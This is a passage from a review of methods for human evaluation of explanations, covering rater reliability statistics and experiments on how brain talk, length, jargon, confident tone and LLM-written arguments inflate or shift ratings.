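Researchers who care about average scores can make up for low agreement by adding raters. The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists have used for over a century, predicts how much this helps. If a single rater's scores have reliability $r$, the average over $k$ raters has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If a single rater's reliability is 0.2, the average score from three raters has a reliability of 0.6/1.4 = 0.43, and the average from twenty has a reliability of 4/4.8 = 0.83. The table applies the formula to some of the figures above, using alpha and the average correlation as rough estimates of a single rater's reliability.

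| Raters | One rater | Average of three | Average of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' crowd workers | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Worked example | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Forecasters, five-point scale | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Huang and colleagues' trained raters | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

The average rating from three trained raters would be more reliable than the average from twenty of the crowd workers. By the same formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about eight forecasters on the five-point scale and 23 on the simpler two-point scale. The layout scores in *EduIllustrate* have an alpha of only 0.30, but their average over all 20 experts would have a reliability of about 0.90, so an alpha that is too low for one person's score may be acceptable for an average.

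In other studies, as expected, averaged ratings were more reliable than single ratings. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people rated a model's readings of what speakers had meant. Single ratings had reliabilities of 0.49 to 0.55, and the averages had acceptable reliability. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* had about 24 sets of ratings for every explanation. Agreement between individuals was low, and the averages were more reliable, but only modestly reliable.

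That study also reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.88. Cronbach's alpha measures whether a rater's answers to different questions rise and fall together, so the high value shouldn't be mistaken for agreement between raters. Here it suggests a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of an explanation influences all their answers. Raters can each have a consistent general impression and still disagree about which explanations are good.

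The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that raters' errors are independent. If one rater is in a bad mood and another misreads a sentence, averaging reduces the effect of their errors. But if technical vocabulary impresses every rater, they all make the same error, and adding more raters makes the average more reliable without making it more accurate.

### Low agreement with reliable averages

Researchers can also measure the reliability of average ratings directly. Steen and Markert (2021) did so for summaries of news articles in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*. Their figures don't carry over to explanations, but the statistics work the same way for both.

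Steen and Markert collected summaries of 100 articles from five sources (four programs and the human-written originals) and hired 60 raters. Each rater scored the summaries of five articles, and three raters scored every summary. To measure split-half reliability, Steen and Markert split the scores at random into two halves that had no raters or articles in common, as though they had run the study twice. They computed an average for each of the five sources in each half, correlated the two sets of averages, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits.

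Coherence scores on a scale from 1 to 7 had an alpha of 0.22 and a split-half reliability of 0.96. Two raters might give the same summary quite different scores, yet the five sources ranked in almost the same order in both halves of the data.

But the 0.96 is a correlation over only five averages, which were well spread out, from 3.52 for the worst source to 5.25 for the best. The same raters would probably produce a much lower correlation if they scored five nearly equal methods. The result also depends on having 60 people. Steen and Markert simulated studies of the same size in which all the sources were equally good, so any difference a test found was a false alarm. With only three raters scoring everything, common significance tests gave false alarms in about 40 percent of trials, instead of the expected 5 percent.

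These tests produce false alarms because they treat every score as independent. Three people who each score 100 summaries from a source provide 300 scores but only three sets of tastes. If two of them happen to like one program's style, their 200 scores are counted as separate evidence in its favour. Statistical models that allow for each rater's preferences avoid most of the false alarms, but with so few raters they also have little chance of detecting a real difference.

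For comparing systems with a fixed number of ratings, Steen and Markert found it better to have each summary scored once, with every rater getting different articles, than to follow the common practice of collecting several scores for the same summary. The average then includes more articles and more people. Researchers can't calculate alpha for this design because no two raters score the same text, so a missing agreement figure isn't always a sign of carelessness. But they do need to say how many people took part, and 58 of the 95 rating studies of summaries that Steen and Markert surveyed didn't give the total.

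### How unreliable ratings weaken correlations

Low reliability also affects studies that compare ratings with something else, such as an automatic score. Random error in either measure pulls the correlation between them towards zero. If $r_{xy}$ is the observed correlation, and $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, the standard correction estimates what the correlation would be without the error:

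$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{R_x R_y}}$$

The same formula gives a rough ceiling on the correlation a study can observe. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of Huang and colleagues' three trained raters has a reliability of about 0.89. ChatGPT's three answers to the same question agreed with an alpha of 0.743, so their average has a reliability of about 0.90. The highest correlation to expect between the two averages is the square root of 0.89 × 0.90, or about 0.89, which is what ChatGPT achieved in its best case. Against three of the crowd workers, the ceiling would have been about 0.54, and ChatGPT would have looked like a mediocre rater because the crowd workers' ratings were unreliable.

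However, unreliable ratings can't explain every weak correlation. In the study of counterfactual explanations, the best automatic measure correlated with human ratings of overall quality at 0.31, and some measures stayed below 0.1. Even if the averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.4, which would be poor for 24 raters, correcting for it would raise the best correlation to only 0.49 and leave the weakest ones below 0.16. Most of the disagreement between those measures and the raters must have some other cause.

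Like the Spearman-Brown formula, the correction assumes that errors are independent. A halo effect violates this assumption and inflates the correlation between two ratings by the same people. Dividing by the reliabilities then inflates it further.

### Agreement on scores and on rankings

A strict rater and a generous one may score explanations differently but still put them in the same order. In *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had five people rate fact-checking explanations that several competing methods generated for 30 news claims. They used alpha to measure agreement on the scores and Kendall's W to measure agreement on the ranking of the methods, where a W of 1 means all the rankings are identical.

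| Quality | Alpha on scores | Alpha after normalising scores | Kendall's W on rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleadingness | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Informativeness | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Soundness | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Readability | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.64 |

Normalising the scores to remove differences in how raters used the scale roughly doubled alpha for three of the four qualities. Alpha was still low, so those differences were only part of the problem. The rankings look much better, and Wang and colleagues take them as support for their human evaluation.

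W isn't corrected for chance, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. Five people who ranked the methods at random would get a W of about 0.2 on average. A W of 0.64 corresponds to an average correlation of 0.55 between two raters' rankings, and a W of 0.79 to a correlation of 0.74. Those correlations still show reasonable agreement. Alpha measures agreement on individual scores, while W measures agreement on the ranking of whole methods, so some of the improvement probably comes from averaging over claims. One method also produced disconnected sentences copied from news reports, and raters could easily agree to rank it near the bottom without agreeing about the rest.

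Asking raters to rank texts instead of scoring them doesn't always improve agreement. In *Towards Explainable Fact Checking*, Augenstein (2021) reports that agreement was also low when raters ranked explanations of fact-checks directly. The suggested causes were that rankings differed by a single place and that raters tended to call explanations tied. When people judged how repetitive summaries were, Steen and Markert found lower agreement for rankings (alpha = 0.18) than for scores (alpha = 0.27). Most of the summaries had little repetition, so raters who weren't allowed ties had to order equally good texts arbitrarily.

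### Is disagreement a flaw in the data?

Low agreement among raters may result from a poorly defined task or from texts that don't reliably differ, as *Evaluation of Text Generation* mentions. Raters may also be careless or want different things from an explanation.

Schuff and colleagues had 75 crowd workers rate 15 systems that answer questions and pick out supporting sentences from Wikipedia as an explanation. Ten were real systems, and the researchers built the other five from correct answers or random material. They measured agreement between raters with a weighted kappa, which counts small disagreements less than large ones. Agreement was 0.42 on whether the answer was correct, 0.30 on whether the explanation helped raters decide if the answer was correct, and 0.33 on whether it helped them understand how the system got there.

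Schuff and colleagues argue that it makes sense to treat low agreement as a sign of bad data, as researchers usually do, only when each item has a right label for raters to find. They wanted to know how people perceive explanations, and those perceptions differ. In their view, training raters until they agree would remove the differences the study was meant to measure. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that Amidei and colleagues made a similar point in 2019. They argued that low agreement may reflect variation in how people interpret language that no study design can remove, and that researchers should report correlations alongside agreement.

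The glenta experiment supports them. Its two groups preferred different explanations because they expected different tasks. Pooling their ratings would have lowered agreement, even though the groups had a good reason to disagree.

Alpha and kappa can't distinguish raters who have different needs from raters who aren't paying attention. Researchers need more data to tell them apart. They could ask the same people to rate the same explanations again a few weeks later, since real preferences should mostly persist and careless ratings should not. They could also record what each rater knows or wants and check whether it predicts the scores. Until researchers explain the variation in this way, it acts as noise in the comparison, even if it reflects real differences between raters.

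Schuff and colleagues argue that noisy responses need not limit an evaluation of whole systems, given suitable statistics. Steen and Markert's results support this for studies with enough raters. Schuff and colleagues, however, had only five raters for each system, and each rater saw only one system. Each system got 125 ratings, but if a fifth of the variation came from the raters' personal standards, these would carry about as much information as 22 independent ratings.

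Five raters per system are enough to detect large differences. On the question about understanding how the system got its answer, correct answers with the right supporting sentences averaged 6.1 out of 7, while correct answers with random sentences averaged 2.3. No plausible mix of strict and lenient raters would produce that gap. But eight of the ten real systems scored between 5.8 and 6.3, many of them only a tenth of a point apart, so with this few raters their order could easily be luck.

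### Why agreement doesn't show that raters are right

A high alpha can come from an easy question. Raters would agree almost perfectly on whether an explanation contains more than 20 words, but their answers wouldn't measure its quality. *ConlangCrafter* (2025), a paper on inventing languages with AI, cites a 2018 argument by Amidei and colleagues that exceptionally high agreement on machine-written text may be a bad sign, because it suggests that the criteria are too simple.

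Raters can also agree because they learned the same standard. Huang and colleagues trained their students with examples of good and bad explanations, and they included high-scoring and low-scoring examples in ChatGPT's instructions. A close match between the students' ratings and ChatGPT's shows that both could apply the researchers' idea of quality, but not that the idea was a good one.

Shared habits also raise agreement between raters, even without training. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), longer explanations tended to get higher scores from people (a correlation of 0.46) and from language models (0.51). Whatever the reason, two raters who both favoured length would agree more often, including about long explanations that were wrong.

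Agreement between raters is weakest as evidence of accuracy when they can't observe the quality they are rating. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), the language models GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 rated explanations on eight qualities across 9,988 prompts. Their ratings correlated at 0.71 for faithfulness and 0.39 for whether an explanation was adequate for the task. The models may share a clear idea of what a faithful explanation looks like, but a rater can't tell from the text whether an explanation is faithful. Adding a third rater with the same idea would raise the agreement without showing that the ratings were accurate.

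## Which features of a text raise its score without improving the explanation?

Raters in Wiegreffe and colleagues' study approved of grammatical explanations more consistently than true ones, but that correlation can't show that the grammar caused the approval. To isolate a feature's effect, researchers have to compare scores for the same explanation written with and without it. Psychologists have done this most often with references to the brain.

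### The curse of knowledge, with and without brain scans

The best-known experiments are in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008), which used descriptions of 18 psychology findings, with four explanations for each. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", which is that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. For example, someone who knows the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80 percent of people know it, when the true figure is 50 percent.

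The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one, that people make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves, only restated the finding. Each also came in a version with an added claim that brain scans trace the curse of knowledge to circuits in the frontal lobe. Experts judged that such additions did not improve an explanation's logic.

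Testing all four combinations (good or circular, with or without brain talk) lets researchers measure how much raters value a real reason and how much they value brain talk. It also shows whether brain talk raises the ratings of circular explanations more than those of good ones.

Raters scored their satisfaction with each explanation from −3 to +3. All three groups (81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts) preferred the good explanations to the circular ones. References to the brain raised the scores that novices and students gave circular explanations. They did not raise the experts' scores for circular explanations, and experts rated good explanations lower when they contained such references.

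The circular explanations in these experiments count as bad because they give no reason, even though they consist mostly of true statements. The results therefore show how well raters notice a missing reason, which is a different skill from noticing a false one.

### Extra words, and a rival to compare with

In the 2008 experiments, the versions with brain talk were always longer, so raters might have been rewarding length. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins tested this in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2015), using four of the original items. They shortened the versions with brain talk and padded the others with uninformative psychological wording, so that each kind came in both lengths.

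| Comparison | Average ratings (−3 to +3) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Good or circular | 0.58 and −0.13 | 0.71 |
| With or without brain talk | 0.34 and 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Long or short | 0.34 and 0.12 | 0.22 |

Extra length and references to the brain each raised the score, and neither effect depended on the other. Giving a real reason raised it about three times as much as either. But if the two effects add up, a long circular explanation that refers to the brain would close nearly two-thirds of the gap between a short circular explanation and a short good one, both without such references.

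Only women rated long explanations higher than short ones (0.38 versus −0.03). Men gave long explanations 0.27 and short ones 0.33. Weisberg and colleagues hadn't expected this difference and couldn't explain it, so it may be due to chance.

In the next experiment, raters saw a good and a circular explanation of the same finding side by side and chose the more satisfying one, or called them equal. They chose the good one 63.5 percent of the time when neither explanation mentioned the brain, 72.0 percent when both did, and 51.7 percent when only the circular one did. Random choice among the three options would give 33 percent.

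Brain talk therefore misled raters when only the circular text contained it, but they still noticed the circularity when both texts did. Researchers who compare two explanation methods could easily have this problem, since one method may produce more scientific-sounding text than the other. However, the drop in performance came mainly from undergraduates. Crowd workers did about as well when only the circular text contained brain talk as when neither text did.

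Raters also gave reasons for their choices. In the two groups that saw information about the brain, raters mentioned the brain in 58 percent of their reasons, and in 84 percent of those they counted it in an explanation's favour. One rater wrote that "brain scans and timing seem more accurate". A few were not persuaded, including an undergraduate who objected that naming frontal lobe areas only tells you where the processing happens.

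A last experiment compared plain references to the brain ("brain scans", "visual area") with technical ones ("fMRI scans", "parietal lobe"). The scores didn't differ, so a mention of the brain in ordinary words was enough. (The paper's abstract gives 322, 255 and 159 raters for the three experiments, while the groups in its methods sections add up to 381, 260 and 170.)

### Borrowing from a more basic science

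Information about the brain may appeal to people because it describes a finding in terms of smaller parts or more basic processes. Philosophers call such explanations reductive. If that is why it appeals, adding chemistry to a biological explanation should raise its score, and adding physics should do the same for a chemical one.

In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) tested whether people rate an explanation higher when it borrows from a more basic science. They used 259 participants and 24 findings from six sciences. For each finding, they wrote a good and a bad explanation that stayed within the science, and a good and a bad one that borrowed from the next more basic science. All four were within four words of the same length. Ratings averaged 1.26 for explanations that borrowed and 1.04 for those that didn't, compared with 1.76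 for good explanations and 0.53 for bad ones.

The small overall advantage varied a lot between sciences. The effect was statistically significant only for psychology, where the borrowed language was about the brain. It was marginal in physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience. In social science, borrowing from psychology lowered the average from 1.13 to 0.90.

The borrowed details may have been relevant in one item, which is about why male anole lizards bob their heads more when another male is near. The good explanation is that they are defending territory and that bobbing is a sign of aggression. The bad one is that they are looking for mates and that bobbing is common in the mating season. With the borrowed details added, both explanations end with a sentence linking aggressive behaviour to testosterone. This adds little to the good explanation. But the bad one hadn't mentioned aggression,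 so the extra sentence gives a clue to the real reason, and raters who gave that version a higher score may have been right.

Experts had approved the items, and a problem with the lizard item doesn't discredit the other 23. But Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018), in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, acknowledge that the added material may have improved some explanations. To avoid this problem, they showed 82 people only the findings and asked which research methods could help explain them. People mostly chose methods from the same science or the next more basic one, which is roughly what scientists do. They also chose brain research more readily than they should have. A preference for more basic sciences thus seems to start from a fairly accurate idea of how the sciences fit together.

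The wider effect may not be real. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, failed to find it in three online experiments with similar and sometimes identical materials. They registered their plans in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists another failure, from a 2023 collection of student projects by Boyce and colleagues. That failure is weaker evidence because the study also found no clear difference between good and bad explanations (p = 0.062), even though that difference was very large in the original. The study may have been too small or too noisy to detect a subtle effect.

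### Brain pictures and the pooled evidence

The separate claim that pictures of brain scans make people believe what they read became famous at about the same time, but it has held up badly. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, traced the idea to two widely cited studies and found little support for it in those studies or in later research. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, tested text and pictures together on college students. Irrelevant sentences about the brain raised the ratings, but adding a brain image had no further effect.

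There is much better evidence that adding neuroscience to an explanation's text raises its ratings. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin that pooled 60 experiments with more than 13,000 people. On average, neuroscience raised laypeople's ratings by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would place a typical explanation above about 60 percent of the others.

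In the meta-analysis, brain talk raised ratings by 0.28 standard deviations in experiments that asked how satisfying or good a text was, or how well people felt they understood it, but by only 0.09 in those that asked whether people agreed with the text or found it convincing. This comparison was post hoc, so it needs testing on new data. If the difference holds, brain talk mostly gives readers a feeling of having understood, and does much less to change what they believe. Scores on questionnaires like the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which ask about that feeling, would then be especially easy to inflate.

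### A lecture hall in Göttingen

Väth and colleagues began with a classroom exercise in a lecture on good scientific practice at the University of Göttingen. Each biology or biochemistry student got one of the four explanations for the curse-of-knowledge item on a slip of paper and scored it from −2 to +2. The exercise ran every year from 2008 to 2022, except for two pandemic years, and 887 students took part.

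| Explanation | Without brain talk | With brain talk |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Circular | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Adding neuroscience language barely changed ratings of the circular explanation and lowered ratings of the good one. These second- and third-year students responded to the good explanation much as the neuroscientists had in 2008, and very differently from the students tested that year.

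The exercise used only one item, and results varied widely between classes. The pattern became stable only after about 400 ratings, or about 100 per version, whereas a class of 50 provides about 12 per version. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 (a plausible guess for a five-point scale), the difference between two averages of 12 ratings has a standard error of about 0.5. This is nearly as large as the 0.55 points by which brain talk lowered the good explanation's score, so a single class could easily show no effect or the opposite one. With 100 ratings per version, the standard error falls to 0.17.

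The classroom results prompted a larger online study with all 18 items. The researchers had hoped for 1,000 people but ran out of time, and 430 people completed all or part of the study, giving 1,624 ratings. Each person saw up to four findings, each with a different type of explanation, and rated the explanations from −3 to +3. The raters ranged from people who hadn't finished school to professors of neuroscience.

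The main results of 2008 were replicated. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20, and language about the brain raised scores mostly among people with less expertise. Raters whose education was comparable to that of the Göttingen students also put the four versions of the curse-of-knowledge item in much the same order as the classes had, with the plain good explanation first.

Several details differed from the original:

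- In 2008, brain talk helped circular explanations more than good ones. Väth and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind.
- The 2008 experts scored circular explanations about the same with or without brain talk. The new experts scored them lower with it.
- The circular explanations did better than in 2008, when they averaged −0.28. Good ones scored almost the same in both studies (0.88 in 2008).

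A change to the texts might explain some of this. Väth and colleagues put the brain talk in a separate sentence so that the wording of the explanation stayed the same. In 2015, Weisberg and colleagues had noticed that brain talk made little difference to the ratings of an item already written that way, and they suspected that the separation made it easier to see that the neuroscience was irrelevant. The new study used German as well as English and a different statistical model, which might also contribute.

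The items mattered about as much as the quality of the explanations. On the statistical model's scale, a good explanation scored about 0.7 higher than a circular one, while the items ranged from 0.91 below average to 0.84 above it. Some findings seem to attract higher scores whatever explanation comes with them. If two equally good methods explain different items, a study could therefore find a large difference between them. Giving both methods the same items avoids this.

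### How far expertise protects

In the online study, the benefit of brain talk shrank as expertise grew. Väth and colleagues numbered six levels of expertise from 0 to 5 and estimated that the benefit disappears at about 3.3. Level 3 is a degree in the natural sciences, and level 4 is a doctorate in neuroscience or a related field. People with a science degree therefore still rated explanations somewhat higher when they included brain talk, while specialists on average rated them lower. The 3.3 figure is only approximate because it relies on the assumption that the effect changes by the same amount at every step.

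A little knowledge may make readers more susceptible to brain talk. The 22 students from the 2008 neuroscience class found it more attractive than the novices did, and in the 2015 experiments undergraduates praised it more often than crowd workers. Weisberg and colleagues suggest that students who are learning how the brain causes behaviour come to expect every explanation to mention the brain. The Göttingen students don't fit this account, though their course was in biology and biochemistry, and the single item may have been unusual.

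In Väth and colleagues' data, experts separated good explanations from circular ones no better than anyone else, and some experienced academics gave a circular one 2 or 3 points out of a possible 3. Experts did much better in *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), for which Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor recruited 580 people with graduate training in six sciences and philosophy. Väth and colleagues report that these experts gave good explanations 1.53 on average and circular ones −0.66. That gap is about three times the one in the online study, so it is too early to conclude that experts can't spot circularity.

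Väth and colleagues suggest that experts overestimate how well they understand their own field. Experts might also fill in a reason from memory without noticing that the text left it out. If so, an expert's high score could reflect knowledge that the text doesn't give to readers who lack it.

Expert raters therefore protect well against decorative detail from their own field. It is less clear that they protect against empty explanations, and there is little reason to expect a chemist to judge a text about the brain more accurately than a layperson would.

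### Jargon covers a gap

Psychologists found that jargon made explanations more satisfying, while researchers in science communication found that it made texts harder to follow. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) reconciled these seemingly contradictory findings in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, using nine experiments with 6,698 people.

One of their questions was why some candy gives off light when crushed. The circular explanation was that because the candy is crushed, "this can result in visible light". A complete explanation gave the steps: crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, which discharges energy that the candy's surroundings absorb and give off again as light. A minimal explanation fell between the two. The researchers then either added jargon, such as colliding "charged leptons", or replaced ordinary words with it.

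The table shows how far jargon moved the average rating compared with the plain version.

| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replacing plain words | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
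| Complete | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon made explanations more satisfying only when they were circular. In other explanations, it had no effect or made them less satisfying. When jargon replaced the plain words of a circular explanation, raters liked the text more even though they understood it less.

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that laypeople notice the gap in a plain circular explanation, but assume that an unfamiliar term fills it. If they read that burning scented candles causes bladder cancer through changes in "base excision repair mechanisms", they suppose that these mechanisms connect the candle to the cancer. When the researchers asked raters how many gaps an explanation had, jargon lowered the count most for circular explanations. Jargon also worked when the terms were invented, such as "dryholysis" for hydrolysis, so the raters can't have been learning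 anything from the words.

These ratings of gaps alone are not strong evidence, because the same people gave both scores and a halo effect could link them. Two further experiments tested the account more directly by making the gaps harder to overlook. Raters in one had to answer a follow-up question that only the complete explanation could have prepared them for, and raters in the other had to explain the phenomenon themselves. Both tasks reduced the appeal of jargon in circular explanations. In the paper's statistical models, the advantage from jargon fell from about 0.95 to 0.55 points after the follow-up question, and from about 1.1 to 0.5 after raters wrote their own explanation.

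About half of jargon's ratings advantage remained even after people discovered they couldn't explain the subject. A single comprehension question is therefore unlikely to correct fully for jargon.

Jargon can also raise scores when readers repeat it in their own explanations. Only 22.3 percent of the explanations that people wrote after reading jargon contained any of it. New raters scored those 0.92 points higher than explanations by writers who had seen no jargon, while the explanations without jargon did not score significantly higher. The people who kept the jargon may already have been better writers.

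The 2015 experiment, in which technical terms raised ratings no more than plain references to the brain did, needn't conflict with this. The phrase "brain scans show" already implies that a mechanism exists. If one such hint is enough to hide the gap in an explanation, replacing it with a more technical one wouldn't raise the rating further.

### When an empty phrase is a useful hint

Cruz and Lombrozo call the higher scores inflated, but they don't think the raters are irrational. Most people have to rely on what others know. They take a technical term as a sign that somebody probably understands the matter, and in several of the experiments such terms made them more willing to leave the question to experts, which is usually wise. Their mistake is to score the explanation as though it had given them that understanding.

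Meyer and Keil (2024), in *Circular but Suggestive*, make a stronger case for the raters. They asked people how much insight single sentences gave them into how things work, on a scale of 100 points. For vocal cords, the options were:

- that they change pitch by making the voice sound higher or lower, which is plainly circular
- that they do it "by modulating the frequency of vibrations" in the air, which is just as circular but uses the language of physics
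- that throat muscles stretch or shorten them, which is an actual mechanism

Across four such items and 260 people, circular sentences with physics or other lower-level detail scored about 12 points higher than plainly circular ones, while real mechanisms scored about 20 points higher than the plainly circular ones. Restating the question in the terms of a more basic science therefore raised scores about 60 percent as much as answering it did.

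Meyer and Keil think that some of this credit is deserved. A reader who learns that changing pitch means changing the frequency of vibrations knows what kind of answer to look for. In a second study, people who found these sentences insightful also tended to say that the sentences narrowed down the possible mechanisms (a correlation of 0.50) and would help them search for more information (0.42). People who already knew the physics gave scores about as high as those who didn't, which would be odd if unfamiliar words were the only reason for the high scores.

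The idea is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Nobody in the study searched for anything, and a halo effect could have raised all three scores. Only 32 of the 178 ratings came from people who said they had already made the connection between the thing and the physics. A better test would give people either a plain or a technical circular sentence and measure which group finds the real mechanism sooner.

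A bare label may be useful for similar reasons. People prefer explanations that also name the phenomenon, even if the name adds nothing, as in the claim that alcohol causes cancer "because it is a carcinogen". One defence of this preference, which Meyer and Keil mention, is that readers take the category as a placeholder for some cause inside the thing. A real name also shows that other people have noticed the phenomenon and gives the reader something to look up, but readers can't tell it from an invented name, which does neither.

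Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor cite a 2012 experiment by Eriksson in which people rated summaries of research papers more highly when the summaries contained meaningless mathematical terms. Those higher ratings are harder to defend, because an equation unrelated to the research doesn't give readers even a clue about where an answer might be.

These cues are tolerably reliable in a textbook but much less so in text from a language model. Technical language used to take years of training to produce, so its presence was some evidence that the writer knew the subject. A language model can use the same terms as easily in an empty explanation as in a good one. Raters who are in the habit of trusting these cues have no obvious reason to stop when they start a rating task.

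### Longer explanations from models

Length is often a fair cue to quality too, and a rater who guessed from word count would do better than chance on many sets of texts. Describing a mechanism takes more words than restating a question, and Cruz and Lombrozo's complete explanations, which had to describe every step, scored well above the circular ones. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor note that people also prefer explanations that mention more causes, and these take more words.

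Length is an unreliable cue when the writer can add text without adding information, as Weisberg and colleagues did with their padding. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found the same weakness with language models. People read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated how likely the answer was to be right. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

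Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how likely an answer was to be correct, so padding affected a judgement about the facts. In the neuroscience experiments, Weisberg and colleagues' raters instead scored how satisfying a text was, and a satisfied reader might still doubt it.

Researchers can report the length of each method's explanations and check whether the preferred method still wins among explanations of similar length. If it doesn't, someone has to read the explanations to find out whether the extra words added anything useful. Cutting every explanation to the same length before asking for ratings is a worse solution, because it would remove useful steps from the better ones along with the padding.

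### A confident tone

A text can also sound confident without giving better reasons. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write answers that were more or less assertive and asked crowd workers to mark the errors. The workers were less likely to notice factual errors in the more assertive answers. The study covered answers in general, but there is no obvious reason why explanations would be less affected.

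The raters in that study were looking for specific errors, so even a separate question about facts was open to influence from the tone.

Confidence is still a useful cue when it varies with accuracy. A colleague who says "I'm certain" about some things and "I think so" about others is telling you something if they are right more often when they say they're certain. Steyvers and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations could convey the same information. With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were right. When the researchers reworded the explanations to express more doubt where the model's internal confidence was low, people's estimates came closer to the models' actual accuracy.

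The same readers who were misled by the model's usual tone made good use of its tone when it reflected how likely the answer was to be right. A rater who sees only one explanation can't tell whether its tone is informative. The rater would need a record of many answers, showing how often the model was right when it sounded sure and when it didn't.

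## Can an explanation make a wrong answer look right?

An explanation can satisfy readers without changing their minds, as explanations that mention the brain often seem to do. To find out whether an explanation has changed minds, researchers have to ask what people think of the answer itself, both with and without the explanation.

### The before-and-after design

In a before-and-after study, people rate an answer, or their belief in a claim, once without an explanation and once with one. The difference between the two ratings measures the explanation's effect. Some researchers ask the same person both times, so that a rater's strictness affects both ratings equally and cancels out. But asking again suggests to people that they should reconsider. Some will change their rating a little to oblige, and others will keep their first rating to look consistent.

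Researchers can avoid this by asking a different group of people each time, but then any difference in how the two groups use the scale looks like an effect of the explanation.

An explanation also tends to come with a verdict. Someone who reads "This is true, because..." may be responding only to "This is true." A study can separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of the reason by including a control group that sees only the verdict.

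### Arguments for and against everyday answers

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Rankel and colleagues (2026) used 100 multiple-choice questions, half about social situations and half about general everyday knowledge. They kept the correct answer to each question and one wrong answer picked at random. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote up to two sentences arguing for each answer and up to two arguing against it. Five people rated each answer with the argument for it, five with the argument against it and five with both, which gave 3,000 new ratings. The scale was 1 (impossible), 2 (technically possible), 3 (plausible), 4 (likely) and 5 (very likely).

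Some of these answers are only slightly wrong. For example, "movie" counts as a wrong answer to "I took my seat, the curtains drew back and I enjoyed the what?"

| Answers | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, correct | 4.11 | −0.26 | −1.39 | −0.75 |
| Social, wrong | 2.34 | +0.47 | −0.49 | +0.05 |
| General, correct | 4.35 | −0.44 | −1.08 | −0.65 |
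| General, wrong | 2.41 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.17 |

The last three columns show the change from the rating with no argument. Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by nearly half a point but lowered those of correct ones. The average change across all answers was +0.1 for the social questions and zero for the general ones, so a study that reported only this average would have found almost no effect.

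Correct answers scored higher on average than wrong ones in every condition, but adding an argument in favour of each answer narrowed the gap. It fell from 1.77 points to 1.03 on the social questions and from 1.94 to 1.05 on the general ones.

Palta and colleagues draw on the philosopher Paul Grice to suggest why an argument for a correct answer might lower its rating. Grice held that people in conversation expect each other to say no more than they need to. If someone argues that an obvious thing is plausible, the listener may conclude that it is at most plausible. In one item, a teacher plays the piano and explains a song to students in the "music room". GPT-4o wrote that this choice "is plausible because it's a common setting", and the average rating fell by one point. The scale may have strengthened the effect, since its midpoint was also labeled "plausible". Rewriting the arguments to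 call the answer "almost certainly right" would be an easy test.

Differences between raters could also explain why, in the "argument for" column, ratings were lower for correct answers and higher for wrong ones. The ratings without arguments came from different raters, in a study that Palta and colleagues published in 2024. If those raters used the ends of the scale more freely, the same pattern would appear even if the arguments had no effect. But this can't explain all the results, because arguments against the wrong answers lowered their already low ratings further.

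Comparing the new ratings with each other avoids the problem. Wrong answers scored higher with an argument for them than with an argument against them, by 0.96 points on the social questions and 0.90 on the general ones. For correct answers, the differences were 1.12 and 0.63. The arguments clearly changed people's ratings. How much of the change was upward is less certain, as is the fall in ratings for correct answers.

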